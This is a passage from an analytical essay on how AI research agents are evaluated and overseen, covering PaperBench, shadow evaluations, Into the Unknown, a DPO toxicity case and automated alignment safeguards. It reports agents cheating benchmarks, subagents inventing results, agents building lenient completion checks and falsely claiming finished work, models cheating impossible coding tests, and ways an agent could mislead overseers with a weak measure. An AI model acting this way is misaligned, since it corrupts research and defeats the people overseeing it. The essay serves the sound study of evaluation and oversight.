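METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure underestimates the model if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding cheating attempts removes the data for several of the longest tasks, which matter most for estimating a long time horizon. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the abilities involved in AI research as increasingly hard to measure.

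The same uncertainty affects individual criteria in Mahmoud and colleagues' study. Late in the medical training with GPT-4o-mini, the panel rejected about 65% of the newly credited criteria by weight, so most of the apparent new progress depended on whose verdicts were used.

PaperBench scores disqualified attempts as zero, as METR usually does. This hardly mattered in 2025, because even if all 10 disqualified runs had scored 100%, the average over the 646 runs would have risen by only 1.5 percentage points. If agents broke the rules as often as they took BaitBench's shortcuts, how cheating is scored could change a replication score more than the choice of model. Benchmarks could report the number of disqualifications and two averages, one that counts disqualified attempts as zero and one that excludes them.

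## When authors judge research that has no published answer

A replication judge can compare a submission with the published paper. Research on an open question has no such reference, so the grader has to decide whether the agent chose a sensible experiment, whether its conclusion follows from the results, and whether the answer is worth having.

Researchers have tried several kinds of grader. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) used AI reviewers to rate five AI-written papers for a workshop. The ratings were favourable or borderline, but nobody compared them with human decisions. *FARS* (2026) used 88 outside researchers to review papers from an automated research system. Their review form included an integrity check because they could not assume good faith. Other developers submit AI-written papers to ordinary blind peer review, which is noisy. When two NeurIPS committees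 reviewed the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the acceptances.

Two projects from 2026 rely on the researcher who posed the question. In shadow evaluations, that researcher reviews the finished work. In *Into the Unknown*, the researcher sets the criteria in advance and a model judge applies them.

### Two questions from unpublished papers

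*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, July 2026) introduced shadow evaluations. An agent gets the central question of a paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors review the agent's attempt as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot find the answer online, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question.

The team, led from Princeton University, used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The "Personas" paper is about whether a language model's personality can be split into traits that researchers can measure and control by changing the model's weights (its internal numbers). The "TabPFN" paper is about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as patient records. These models can become less accurate when new data differ from the examples they were given. The agent had to design a detector that works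 without the right answers, raises an alarm when accuracy drops, and ignores harmless changes in the data.

The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. For each question, it had six days (including a 24-hour extension), $3,000 of credit for Anthropic's models, a separate GPU budget and full internet access. People intervened only to grant the extension, fix a bug in the scaffold and ask for a more readable rewrite.

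| Paper | Quality (of 4) | Clarity (of 4) | Significance (of 4) | Originality (of 4) | Overall (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personas | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2, reject |
| TabPFN | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1, strong reject |

David Africa, an author of the original Personas paper, thought the agent had picked its five traits by hand and trained on small datasets with little justification. The agent also trained the model on text full of words associated with a trait, then measured that trait mainly by counting those words, which could make the control look better than it was.

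Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN attempt, objected most strongly to the agent's reasoning. The agent had tested a few signals inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen also recognised the detector the agent recommended as an existing method or part of one. Both reviewers found the writing very hard to follow.

A careful outsider could have noticed that the agent tested a few signals and drew a conclusion about all of them, but recognising the detector took knowledge of the field. Although the question had no published answer, Nguyen, the reviewer, already knew part of it and could confirm from his own work that the signals the agent tried do not work.

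The authors also praised the agent's literature reviews and said its first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. Africa thought one finding might be significant. Earlier work had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in general, but the agent found that training on the style of such answers, without the harmful content, did not have this effect.

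### What the logs show about the failures

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that the team spent over a hundred hours on the logs. One transcript from the project contains 554 tool calls by the main agent and 79 uses of subagents. *Transect* (2026) re-examines this transcript and attributes it to Claude Opus 4.7.

On the Personas question, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. On the TabPFN question, it considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, based on small experiments and artificial changes to the data. It had more than 100 hours left but never returned to the choice of approach. Both runs ended with over half of the model credit unspent, and both papers broke the conference's page limit, which would have got them rejected without review.

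The agent could also use a reviewing subagent that saw only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form. The subagent never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. Its final reviews raised many of the authors' objections, including the hand-picked traits, the circular word count and the general conclusion drawn from six signals. However, it listed them among many minor complaints, and the agent mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims.

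Kirgis and colleagues suggest that agents may be better at judging research than at doing it, in which case such reviews could help train them. They also acknowledge that this evidence is limited because both papers were bad. A reviewer that rejects everything would have been right both times, just as a judge that fails every criterion looks accurate on a poor replication. Testing whether the subagent can recognise good research would require giving it papers that the authors would accept.

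The team also read the code and the raw model calls and found no significant reward hacking, which they define as hiding or misrepresenting experiments to support a better-looking conclusion. The agent tended to start with attractive claims and drop them when the evidence contradicted them. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught all five. Some collaborators argued that settling early for a negative result is close to reward hacking, since it is an easy way to finish a paper. The agent had to hand in a paper and could not just report that it had failed.

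To check whether the scaffold had caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues reran the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent found a dataset with real changes but otherwise failed in similar ways. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. The paper gives no author's score for this attempt.

### Reviewers with an answer of their own

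Both reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and both had already answered the question their own way. Africa wrote in his draft review that the agent's work "basically misses the point of our paper", but marked this as an aside he would leave out of a real review. This is the bias that Kirgis and colleagues warn about, but his main objections do not depend on it, because a circular measure is a problem whatever approach the reviewer prefers.

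The organisers also had views on self-improving AI. Kapoor and Narayanan say they are known for a particular position in that debate, and the paper describes members of the core team as doubting that self-improvement will soon lead to runaway progress. One core team member, Stephan Rabanser, is also an author of the original TabPFN paper. Before the experiment, twelve collaborators gave a median 30% chance that the authors would rate an agent's paper a weak accept or better, so the rejections were not a surprise.

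The scores were 1 and 2 out of 6, so mild bias probably did not change either verdict. Bias would matter much more for a paper near the borderline, which stronger agents will presumably produce.

Two papers are also too few to estimate how often Claude Opus 4.8 would succeed on other questions, though the shadow evaluations are good evidence of how it failed on these two. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, defend small studies of this kind because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to specify and grade automatically.

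### Criteria fixed before the work exists

*Into the Unknown* covers more questions by moving the author's judgement to the start of the process. Ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. About half are exploratory, such as finding out how much hardware noise a quantum method can tolerate. The agent gets the original paper with its code and data, and must submit a new paper with its own code and logs.

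Each scientist described the direction in two or three sentences and stated what a successful paper would need. Claude Opus 5 expanded this into a task description and two rubrics, which the scientists then corrected line by line, making 112 edits in total. Some edits made a criterion fairer. For example, one scientist replaced a required software setting with the physical condition it enforces, so that other ways of meeting the condition would count. Other edits made a standard more precise, such as changing success on a "vast majority" of five test functions to success on at least four.

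The agent sees all the conditions, whereas PaperBench and Replica hide their rubrics. Hiding the conditions would be hard to justify here, because the agent has no finished paper to help it infer what the scientist wants.

One rubric covers integrity, for example whether the reported numbers match the logs. The other covers completeness (whether the required files and analyses are there) and sufficiency (whether the work meets the scientist's conditions for success). A submission is valid only if it passes every criterion in both. GPT-6 Astra graded each submission four times, and a criterion counted as passed if at least three of the gradings passed it.

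None of the 135 submissions was valid. In the table, the last two columns count submissions out of 15 for each agent.

| Agent's model | Integrity criteria passed | Other criteria passed | Submissions passing all integrity criteria | Submissions passing at least 90% of sufficiency criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 | 3 |
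| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 66.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 52.9% | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% | 51.8% | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 44.3% | 0 | 0 |

The pass rate of zero is partly due to the rule that a submission must pass every criterion. If a rubric had 50 criteria and the judge got each verdict right 98% of the time, independently, a perfect submission would pass only 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). But most submissions were not close to passing. Even GPT-6 Astra passed 90% of the sufficiency criteria on only 4 of 15 tasks, and its scores may be too generous because it was also the judge.

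No one has yet carried out these follow-ups, so nobody knows whether a person could pass them. PaperBench, by contrast, has human attempts for comparison. Some of the follow-ups require a new method to beat an old one by a set margin, and if that is impossible, even excellent work will fail.

The researchers also read the records of 64 submissions and found habits much like those in the shadow evaluations. In 58, the agent was too lenient when checking its own work. Claude Fable 5, for example, left four planned experiments out of its schedule, then built a completion check from that schedule, so the check showed all 41 runs as done. In 34, the agent noticed an unmet requirement and wrote it up as a limitation instead of fixing it. The agents had no time limit, and an agent's longer runs did not score better than its shorter ones, so lack of time does not explain these failures.

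### Different verdicts on the same model's honesty

The two projects' findings about Claude Opus 4.8 seem to conflict. Kirgis and colleagues found no misrepresented results in the model's final papers. In *Into the Unknown*, the judge found that 12 of the model's 15 submissions contained numbers that contradicted the evidence, and 9 contained false claims of completed work.

Some of this difference comes from what each team looked for. The integrity rubric penalises any mismatch between a paper and its code, including careless ones, while Kirgis and colleagues looked for deceptive results. Their agent also had instructions to check its subagents. The judge may also have been too strict. The scientists later assessed some of the submissions, but they received the papers, which are not enough to check verdicts that depend on code and logs.

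### Later models

Neither project tested Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in the autumn. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both, along with four other models, on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None of the six met the standard for Epoch's employees. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes that it can't yet, based on early results from a test called InnovationEval.

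Agents have improved quickly at shorter tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that their success rate on internal research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. Their ability to judge what is new may be improving more slowly. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that, in a biology exercise, Claude Mythos 5.2 overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work. Nguyen had a similar complaint about the detector that Claude Opus 4.8 recommended.

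### Checking the rubrics against their authors

*Into the Unknown* tested its rubrics by having each original paper's author read three follow-ups, written by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The authors knew that all three were AI-written, but not which agent had written which. They assessed whether each follow-up met the goal, identified its major weaknesses, and judged whether it came near the quality and impact of their own paper. The researchers split the answers into separate criticisms and checked them against the rubrics and the judge's verdicts.

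| Question to the author | Criticisms | Covered by a rubric | Judge also agreed | Share covered and agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did it meet the goal? | 41 | 41 | 41 | 100% |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 125 | 104 | 78% |
| Is it near your paper's quality and impact? | 73 | 55 | 35 | 48% |

The perfect agreement in the first row is encouraging, because the authors fixed the criteria before seeing any submission. It is also the easiest agreement to get, because the people who judged the papers had set the conditions themselves and co-wrote *Into the Unknown*.

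A bigger problem is that the test counts only criticisms that authors made, so a judge that marked every criterion as failed would have agreed with all of them. The figures are therefore similar to recall, and the study has no equivalent of precision. Measuring that would require authors to check faults that the judge found but they had not mentioned. The comparison also leaves out GPT-6 Astra's submissions, which scored highest and whose remaining faults may be harder to find.

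The disagreements about quality were mostly matters of judgement. One author complained that the papers "do not tell a story", which no criterion covered. In another case, the follow-up replaced a hand-designed description of an atom's surroundings with a learned one. Its author objected that the paper summarised earlier work without showing how that work had motivated the new method. Two criteria addressed this, and the judge passed both because the paper compared its method with many others. The author disputed only whether those comparisons explained the design.

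### What an author can settle in advance

An author who helps with a replication rubric knows what happened in the experiment and can look up whether a certain loss function is correct. The scientists in *Into the Unknown* could only say what evidence would convince them.

| | PaperBench | *Into the Unknown* | Shadow evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the author knows | The published method and results | The earlier paper and the field | An unpublished answer to the same question |
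| What the author supplies first | Clarifications and rubric corrections | A direction, conditions for success and rubric edits | A question and advice on budgets |
| What the agent sees | The paper and clarifications | All the conditions | The question, its background and the review form |
| Who grades the work | A model judge | A model judge | The author |

A mistake in a replication rubric is usually in how a requirement is worded or how much weight it gets. In a rubric for new research, the author may also be wrong about the science, for instance by requiring an impossible improvement.

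Much of what makes an experiment trustworthy doesn't depend on its outcome, so an author can specify it beforehand. *Into the Unknown* requires, for example, a dated plan written before the evaluation runs and separate training logs for repeated runs. For the question about hardware noise, a rubric could require realistic noise levels and a definition of failure even if no one knows where the method fails.

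Flaws that arise from a particular result are harder to foresee. Nobody writing a rubric for the TabPFN question would have known that the agent would test a few signals and declare the whole approach impossible. A general criterion that conclusions must not go beyond the evidence would cover this, but the judge would still have to find the flaw itself, as a reviewer does. A rubric can also miss unexpected successes. Africa's favourite finding was about what did not happen after training on a certain style, and a checklist for the original question might have given it no credit.

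A paper can also meet a list of requirements without answering the question. The Personas task required a method of changing traits, evidence about whether the traits are independent, and a test on behaviour the agent had not trained for. The agent attempted all three in its paper. A rubric with only those items might have given the paper a respectable partial score, but Africa rejected it because the traits, data and measurements were poorly chosen.

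*Into the Unknown* proposes turning authors' objections into new criteria as agents improve. Some objections would be easy to convert. After Africa's review, for example, a rubric could require a measure of each trait that does not rely on the vocabulary of the training text. The complaint about motivation is harder to convert. A criterion could require the agent to state which shortcoming of earlier methods led to each design choice. But because the agent sees the criteria, it could finish the work and then add a plausible sentence for each choice. The judge might accept these sentences even if they did not convince the author.

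Criteria based on past objections will also be tailored to the agents whose work prompted those objections. To find out whether the criteria help more generally, the researchers would need to apply them to new submissions and ask the authors to review those too. *Into the Unknown* does not report such a second round.

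## Whether judged replication resembles overseeing an unfamiliar alignment experiment

One of the 20 papers in PaperBench is about alignment, so researchers can use the same experiment to compare grading a replication with overseeing new research.

### An alignment paper inside PaperBench

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied what happens inside a language model when training makes it less offensive. They gave GPT-2 medium, a small and old model, 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. Perspective API, an automatic scorer, gave the model's continuations an average toxicity score of 0.453 on a scale from 0 to 1.

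To find where the model represents toxicity, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to tell toxic online comments from harmless ones. The probe corresponds to a direction in the model's internal space. They then looked for neurons that push the model's output in that direction, and found several that make swear words or insults more likely.

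Next they trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each training example has a prompt *x*, a preferred continuation *y*⁺ (here a harmless one) and a rejected continuation *y*⁻ (a toxic one). DPO minimises

loss = −log σ( β [ log( π(*y*⁺|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁺|*x*) ) − log( π(*y*⁻|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁻|*x*) ) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives a continuation, π₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model comes to favour harmless continuations more than it did originally.

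Toxicity fell to 0.208, and the model still predicted ordinary text almost as well. Its weights had barely changed, and the toxic neurons remained. They were less active because many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted the signals reaching them. When the researchers multiplied the weights that trigger seven of these neurons by ten, toxicity returned to 0.458. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the model's ability to write toxic text without removing it, which would help explain why this kind of training is so easy to undo.

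PaperBench's rubric for this paper has 96 leaves: 36 for Code Development, 44 for Execution and 16 for Result Match. Result Match leaves make up 17% of the total, compared with 7% in the whole benchmark. Starace and colleagues thank Andrew Lee, the paper's first author, among others, for validating the rubrics.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 18.1% on this paper in 2025. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 45.7% in 2026, when Chen and colleagues ran it as a comparison for their AiScientist system. The gap between these scores exaggerates the progress. With the IterativeAgent scaffold, o1 already averaged 30.3% in 2025, and one of its three runs reached 44.0%. The 2026 agent also had twice as much time, and a different judge graded its work.

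### A replication can be right about an incomplete explanation

A score of 100% would mean the agent had rebuilt these experiments and obtained matching results, but not that the paper's explanation was right. Later work suggests the explanation was incomplete.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Andrew Lee, did that work in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). They set the activity of selected neurons in the original model to its level after DPO and changed nothing else. If DPO works mainly by reducing the activity of toxic neurons, this change should produce most of the drop in toxicity. The table shows toxicity scores for GPT-2 medium and three newer models.

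| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Only the 256 most toxic neurons changed | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2% |

Most of the effect came from small shifts across the other neurons, including greater activity in many that push away from toxicity. Changing four large groups of neurons together reduced toxicity about as much as DPO did, or more.

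The original measurements can still be correct. Amplifying seven neurons brings toxicity back, but this does not show that DPO reduced toxicity by quietening them. An agent could replicate this result exactly and earn every Result Match point for it without getting any closer to knowing how DPO works. A replication benchmark should award those points, because the agent did what the task asked.

### The same experiment without the paper

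Suppose that nobody had written the paper, and an agent proposed the experiment, ran it and reported the same conclusion. The table gives illustrative questions an overseer might ask, which are not taken from PaperBench's rubric.

| Question | Grading a replication | Overseeing a new experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code compute the DPO loss correctly? | Check it against the paper | Check it against the definition of DPO |
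| Did the model see the same prompts before and after training? | Check the code and log | Check the code and log |
| Did training use the right data? | Check it against the paper | Check it against the agent's plan |
| Is the drop in toxicity the right size? | Compare it with 0.453 and 0.208 | No number to compare with |
| Does amplifying seven neurons restore toxicity? | Compare it with 0.458 | Someone has to think of this test first |
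| Does the toxicity score measure toxicity? | Not asked | Has to be asked |
| Could another mechanism explain the result? | Not asked | Has to be asked |
| Does it hold for more dangerous models? | Not asked | Has to be asked |

Questions about code and execution, which make up 80 of the 96 leaves, mostly still apply to an unfamiliar alignment experiment. However, the judge of a replication can compare it with a published paper that expert reviewers accepted, whereas the only description of a new experiment may be the agent's own plan. Checking the work against that plan can establish that the agent did what it intended, but not that the plan was good.

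An overseer of an unfamiliar experiment can still use criteria about results, but only in a weaker form. The overseer can require repeated runs, a measure of uncertainty, and a prediction written down before the experiment, but not a specific result, such as toxicity falling to about 0.21.

None of PaperBench's leaf types covers the last three questions. This is reasonable for replication, where the paper's measurements and claims are taken as given, but the value of a new experiment's result depends on the answers.

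Lee and colleagues scored toxicity with Perspective API because earlier studies had. Yang and colleagues used a different classifier, Detoxify, and also found a large drop, which is reassuring. But both classifiers are automatic and might miss contempt expressed politely.

A less obvious problem is that Lee and colleagues used the probe both to find the toxic neurons and to steer the generation of the toxic examples that DPO trained on. The words most closely associated with the probe are nearly all obscenities. If it mainly tracks swearing, both the training and the explanation may be more about swearing than about toxicity in general. An agent would earn credit under a replication rubric for using the probe in both places, because the paper did. An overseer of a new experiment should ask whether using the same probe for both makes the explanation look better than it is.

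It is also unclear whether the finding applies to other models. The toxic neurons accounted for 24% of the effect in GPT-2 medium but only 3% in Llama 3.1 8B. Even the larger of these models is far less capable than the systems alignment researchers worry about most, and stopping a model from swearing may have little in common with stopping it from deceiving people.

### Checks that work without a reference

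*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes large-scale alignment experiments that AI agents ran as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, invented ways of training small models to behave better, for example to deceive less or to resist harmful requests. For each of ten such problems, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to raise a combined score on three to five public benchmarks.

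For each benchmark, the researchers calculate how much of the possible improvement a method achieves:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (best possible score − original score)

The combined score is the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, its ordinary average is 60%, but its geometric mean is 0. PaperBench's weighted average would let the first two results make up for the third.

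The researchers relied on several safeguards:

| Safeguard | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Agents write up each method before seeing any results, and cannot change the text afterwards | Explanations invented to fit the results |
| One model checks the code for forbidden data, and another compares it with the write-up | Shortcuts, and experiments that differ from their description |
| A separate program runs the tests, and agents never see the test examples | Training on the test |
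| The agents do not know about one further benchmark | Methods that work only on the benchmarks they optimise |
| Tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions | Improvements that damage the model in other ways |
| Simulated conversations with an adversarial user, and trials on models up to 4.7 times larger | Methods that fail in other settings |

The second safeguard closely resembles a Code Development leaf, except that it uses the agent's frozen write-up instead of the published paper. This is good evidence that such checks can carry over to new research in practice.

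On all ten problems, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers contributed ideas for seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on each. The paper does not present this as a fair comparison, because the humans could not revise their ideas after a trial and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

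When the agents in the experiments optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. An experiment that measures toxicity with a single score could fail in the same way.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose these problems because people had already built benchmarks for them, so the project did not have to solve the hardest part of oversight. Their monitors ran on the same model as the agents, so a monitor could overlook the same mistakes as the agent it was checking.

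The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) is optimistic about this kind of work in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he says he is most hopeful about research that people can evaluate through experiments and formal methods. Conceptual research is harder because people evaluate it mainly by thinking about it, which he considers a weak method. But he argues that automated experiments could test and improve ways of overseeing AI, including ways of detecting hidden goals, and that these could then help with the conceptual work.

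In the comments on his essay, Carlsmith grants that research on making AI more capable may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research. Another commenter objects that ordinary science also depends heavily on conceptual work. The toxicity paper supports that objection, since its central measurements held up but later researchers revised its interpretation of them.

Breaking the work into small checks is another reason to expect some resemblance. Someone who could not have invented the toxicity experiment could still confirm that it used the same prompts before and after training. A weaker overseer could therefore check much of a stronger agent's work if someone competent had written the rubric. Starace and colleagues suggest using models to criticise draft rubrics, which may help, but the model would have to detect that a check on the probe was missing.

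Faraday also offers some support. It has 27 billion parameters and gets better work out of a coding model that Falck and colleagues describe as having an estimated 5 trillion. But the larger model was following instructions, so the experiment did not test whether a small model can detect that a larger one is hiding something.

### Grading without an answer key

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) indicates more directly what a judge loses without a reference. Six configurations of two language models answered questions from Taiwanese national examinations, including short-answer, essay and mathematics questions, and also graded the answers.

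For 12 questions, Lin had the judges grade the same answers in three ways: with the official answer and detailed marking criteria, with only the official answer, and with neither. The examining board had published no official answer for some essay questions, so there was less to withhold from the judges on those.

Lin measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers. A value of 1 means it does not matter which judge does the grading. The correlation was 0.880 when judges had both the criteria and the official answer, and 0.888 when they had only the official answer, so removing the criteria made no measurable difference. When Lin removed the official answer too, the correlation fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks. The judges' reasoning effort, which had hardly mattered before, now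 affected how much their grades differed from their original ones.

The effect depended on whether a judge could work out the answer itself. On a mathematics question, the judges separated good answers from bad ones as well as before. On questions where they needed the key, the spread between answers shrank to about a third of its original size.

In a replication, the published paper acts as the answer key. Lin's result suggests that a judge's reliability on PaperBench may depend heavily on having the paper, and that a judge might score less consistently and more leniently without it. Leniency is the worse problem in safety work, where wrongly accepting a flawed experiment can do far more harm than asking for another experiment.

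The comparison is limited because exam answers are short and an official answer often contains most of what the criteria ask for. A research paper is harder to reduce to a checklist, so criteria probably matter more in PaperBench. The study also had no human markers, so it measured agreement among judges but not whether their marks were right.

Unlike exam answers, experiments can be rerun by a judge. A judge could recompute the DPO loss or rescore the model's output, much as Lin's judges could solve the mathematics question. But to find out whether quietened neurons explain the drop in toxicity, the judge would have to design and run a new experiment, as Yang and colleagues did.

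### Mistakes that look convincing

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, makes the most developed case against relying on such oversight. It considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps researchers assess whether the next is safe, and argues that the assessment could be badly wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage it.

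The argument starts from tasks that have no clear criteria and that people systematically misjudge, such as deciding what a measurement implies about a model's alignment. Researchers cannot give a powerful model the chance to cause a disaster and watch what it does, so they must use substitutes such as honesty tests. Training agents on human approval removes only the mistakes people notice.

Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that tests a model for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model could infer from the name that it is being tested. A rubric written for human researchers would probably not have a criterion for this.

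Science often corrects its mistakes through later work. Yang and colleagues, for example, revised the explanation of DPO within a year, and the delay harmed no one. Bowkis and colleagues point out that alignment research may not get this opportunity, because a mistaken assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

Combining results is another problem. Suppose a model is unsafe, and each of five experiments has a 20% chance of missing this. If their errors are independent, all five miss it with probability

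0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about 1 in 3,000

If half of that 20% comes from a flaw the experiments share, such as a bad measure of deception, that flaw has a 10% chance of making all five fail together. The probability of missing the danger is then at least 0.1, more than 300 times higher, even though each experiment is as reliable as before.

A weighted average of rubric criteria does not account for this. In the toxicity experiment, many separate checks could pass while depending on the same probe. Bowkis and colleagues think existing proposals for dividing oversight into easier parts have no good solution either.

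Deliberate deception would make oversight harder still. Bowkis and colleagues report that on impossible coding tasks, GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples, and Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. Reruns can expose invented numbers, but an agent could mislead an overseer without inventing any. For example, an agent trying to make DPO look effective could choose a toxicity scorer that misses subtle insults, describe the choice openly, run everything correctly, and pass all the code and execution checks.

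On well-measured problems, judged replication resembles overseeing an unfamiliar alignment experiment closely enough to be useful. The resemblance weakens as more of the conclusion depends on the choice of measure and the interpretation, and neither Chen, Wen and Kirchner nor Carlsmith claims otherwise.

### A test of transfer

None of these studies measures whether a judge that grades replications well also oversees new alignment experiments well. A direct test could use experiments that the organisers have finished but not published, as in the shadow evaluations. The toxicity paper would be a poor choice because most current models have probably read both it and the follow-up.

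For each experiment, the organisers would prepare some sound submissions and some with a single serious flaw. The flaws should be of four kinds: a coding error, a run that did not happen as described, a measure that does not capture what it should, and a conclusion that the evidence does not support. The organisers would instruct an agent to hide the flaw in some of the flawed submissions. The original researchers would confirm that each flaw was serious enough to justify rejecting the work.

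Every judge would then grade the same submissions under three conditions:

| Condition | What the judge has |
|---|---|
| Replication | The finished paper and a full rubric |
| No results | The question, the method and the rubric, without expected results |
| New research | The question and the agent's own plan |

Let *s* be the share of sound submissions that the judge accepts and *t* the share of flawed ones that it rejects. A judge that guesses has *s* + *t* − 1 = 0, and a perfect one has 1. The amount that transfers is then

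transfer = (*s* + *t* − 1 for new research) / (*s* + *t* − 1 for replication)

If a judge accepts 90% of sound work in both conditions, but its detection of flaws falls from 80% to 40%, transfer is 0.3 / 0.7, or 43%. The organisers should calculate this separately for each kind of flaw, because an average wouldn't show that a judge might keep nearly all its ability to find coding errors while losing nearly all its ability to find unsupported conclusions.

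The test would need to be fairly large. Distinguishing an 80% detection rate from a 60% one takes about 80 flawed submissions per condition if each condition uses different submissions, and fewer if every condition uses the same ones. The test should also include several judges, some weaker than the agents they oversee. Scores on a test like JudgeEval would be a useful guide for choosing an overseer if the judges that do best on replication also do best on new research, but not if the ranking changes a lot.

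Planted flaws can only represent errors that somebody has thought of, but Bowkis and colleagues worry most about errors that people do not recognise. To cover some of those, the organisers could add published experiments whose explanations experts accepted at first and later research overturned, and use only judges trained before the correction appeared. Access to the original paper might make a judge worse on these experiments, because a wrong explanation would match the paper, which serves as the answer key.
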